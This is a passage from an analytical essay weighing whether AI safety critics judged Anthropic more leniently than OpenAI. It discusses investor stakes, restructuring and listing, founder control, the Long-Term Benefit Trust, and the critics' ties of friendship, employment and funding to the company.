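The same issue reported that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, had turned down $500 million from Nvidia at a $7 billion valuation, which would have given Nvidia about 7% of the company. Hugging Face told the Financial Times that it did not want a single dominant investor that could sway its decisions. Amazon owns about twice that proportion of Anthropic, and Google owns nearly as much as Amazon. Hugging Face could refuse more easily because it has lower expenses than a frontier lab. But its reason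 for refusing applies at least as well to Anthropic, and Transformer didn't make the comparison. If safety critics have been too relaxed about technology companies' money, they seem to have been relaxed about it at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's listing

Mowshowitz's tone toward the two companies differs most here. He called OpenAI's restructuring potentially the largest theft in human history, but gave Anthropic's filing a mixed review. Someone reading only the headlines might suspect favouritism.

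However, by theft Mowshowitz meant that OpenAI's nonprofit was losing its claim to profits above the caps. No charity had such a claim on Anthropic's profits, so the company's listing didn't take one away. Anthropic's earlier investors even lost a board seat.

Mowshowitz also criticised Anthropic sharply, both for playing down the danger of its technology and for planning to pursue recursive self-improvement. The second criticism, which concerns the speed of AI development, is a serious one from a writer who fears a race to build machines smarter than people, and it resembles what he said about Stargate.

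Mowshowitz did defend Anthropic on one point, though without appealing to its leaders' good character. Some people accused the company of hiding its third-quarter results because its October filing did not include full accounts for the period. He replied that Anthropic could not have prepared them to the required standard in 26 days, and predicted that it would add them in the next version. Anthropic's later filings did include figures for the first nine months of the year.

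Critics who worry about concentrated power should have paid more attention to the founders' control of Anthropic. Mowshowitz expects the seven founders to run the company indefinitely. Rijo reported that Amodei also votes the Anthropic shares held by two charities, though this adds little to the founders' power while they already control the general vote.

OpenAI's critics mostly argued that investors should not be able to weaken the body that guards the mission. Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the founders and staff can overrule, but not the investors. A trust that insiders can overrule may still fail when the public needs it, for example if its directors want to delay a profitable model and the staff don't. Mowshowitz listed the founders' power among his main points, but he treated it as a fact about the company rather than as a scandal.

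Hashim made the opposite complaint, that going public would "inevitably weaken" Anthropic's governance. The danger is that a listed company's managers watch its share price, and so do employees whose savings are in its stock. But Hashim's prediction was too confident, because the founders' share stops outside shareholders from taking over, and the prospectus gave outsiders far more information about who can overrule the trust. In the same issue, Transformer reported that OpenAI wanted to go public before Anthropic, but made no similar prediction about OpenAI. The reason may only be that Hashim's essay was about Amodei, but the newsletter was harder on Anthropic on this subject too.

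### The data centre with no counterpart

Much of the criticism of OpenAI's Gulf deals concerned the Abu Dhabi data centre, and Anthropic is not known to have agreed to build anything like it. There will therefore be more critical articles about OpenAI's dealings with the Gulf than about Anthropic's, and a reader who only counts them may mistake the difference for bias.

Aschenbrenner and Mowshowitz both worried about who could seize the chips or use them remotely, and a shareholder can do neither. These critics would be applying a double standard if Anthropic announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi and they accepted it, but their silence about a share sale is not evidence that they would.

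### Friends, jobs and donations

Many safety critics know people at Anthropic, have worked with them or may one day receive money from them. Critics with such ties might judge the company more leniently without meaning to.

Some of the ties date from Anthropic's first years. Bankman-Fried, who led its second funding round, was then one of the effective altruism movement's largest donors. Abu Dhabi later acquired a large part of his exchange's stake, so one of the Gulf holdings that critics now object to began as an investment by a donor many of them knew. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of the same movement, has recommended jobs at Anthropic, and some Anthropic researchers came through AI safety training programmes.

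Holden Karnofsky shows how close the ties can be. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work that now calls itself Coefficient Giving. He is married to Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic in January 2025. In early 2026 Anthropic revised its policy on handling dangerous models and dropped what many safety researchers had understood as a promise to pause development if the risks became too high. Karnofsky publicly defended the change.

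Other people attacked it, and EA Forum users disagreed about whether to discount his arguments because of his position. Some thought readers should look only at the reasoning, while others thought someone with so much to gain deserves extra scrutiny. Both views have some merit, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who makes it, but few readers have the time or knowledge to check every argument themselves. The dispute is also evidence that safety critics were not generally reluctant to criticise Anthropic, since they accused it of breaking a promise, as they had accused OpenAI.

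Donations may matter more in future. Each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price. If all seven give away 80%, they will donate about $112 billion. Global health and animal welfare are likely to receive much of it, but even 1% would give AI safety groups more than $1 billion. Employees are giving too, and many could sell shares before the listing, when investors offered to buy about $6 billion of stock.

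Some of the groups that stand to benefit test AI models or propose rules for the companies that make them. If a drug company paid for the institute that tests its drugs, people would rightly doubt the results, even if every scientist there was honest. Even without instructions from Anthropic, a safety group would know that a report calling for the company to stop training models might put off donors who own its shares. Groups that recommend milder measures could grow faster simply because more donors agree with them.

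According to one forecast on the EA Forum, money from Anthropic shares might make up more than 40% of the funding for AI safety charities within five years. The share may be lower, because governments now pay for some of this work, for instance at the UK's AI Security Institute, and foundations with no link to effective altruism have begun to fund it too. Donors connected to Anthropic may also want independent criticism of the company and pay for it.

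This money can't explain much of the reaction to the memo. In July 2025 Anthropic's latest valuation was about a twenty-fourth of its value at the listing, and its staff could not yet donate nearly as much. Friendship and shared workplaces are more plausible influences on what critics wrote that summer. By October 2026 critics had much more to lose by offending Anthropic's shareholders, but Mowshowitz still accused the company that month of playing down the danger of its technology.

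Safety researchers once had similar ties to OpenAI. Many supported it in its early years, and 80,000 Hours encouraged people to work there. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and some people who argue about both companies online still own OpenAI shares. These ties did not stop the later attacks on OpenAI, though they may have delayed them. None of this shows that a friendship, job or donation changed what any particular critic wrote about Anthropic, but it gives readers a reason to ask critics of either company what ties they have.

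### Whether critics trusted Anthropic more

The better argument for a double standard concerns an excuse both companies made, that they had to keep up with their competitors. When OpenAI made it, *Not for Private Gain* answered that OpenAI's mission did not require it to build AGI first. Critics could also have told Amodei that Anthropic's mission did not require it to be at the frontier.

Some people did object to Anthropic. One EA Forum response to the idea that competition traps the company was that nobody forces it to race, and that critics should not let it use this excuse. But that argument did not lead to a campaign on the scale of the one against OpenAI.

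Favouritism may explain why critics concentrated on OpenAI, but a simpler explanation is that they had limited time and a better chance of changing something there. OpenAI was changing a charity's control over its business, and attorneys general have the power to protect charitable assets. Critics could therefore ask two attorneys general to stop the restructuring, and doing so won real concessions. At Anthropic, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over the directors' duty to the public. An open letter to the same officials about Qatar's investment would have had little chance of changing anything.

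Some critics may also have given Anthropic the benefit of the doubt because they trusted its leaders. Its defenders point out that the company employs many people who left OpenAI over safety, and who would be hard to deceive and might leave again. Critics can fairly rely on this evidence, but it is weaker now than it was in 2021 because those employees own shares that have since risen enormously in value. Someone who would resign over an obvious lie may still be slow to see a problem that would cost them a fortune. Sincere leaders can also convince themselves that whatever the company needs is right.

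The charge that safety critics went easy on Anthropic is weak when applied to Gulf shareholders. Critics said little about MGX's stake in OpenAI, and Hashim, the only prominent critic compared here who objected to a Gulf government owning part of a lab, was writing about Anthropic. Critics were angrier about OpenAI's restructuring, but what its nonprofit gave up mostly justifies that. The charge is more persuasive when applied to profit caps. Critics who told OpenAI that investors should not keep unlimited gains from AI had the same reason to tell Anthropic, since Amazon's gains from its stake are already well over $100 billion.
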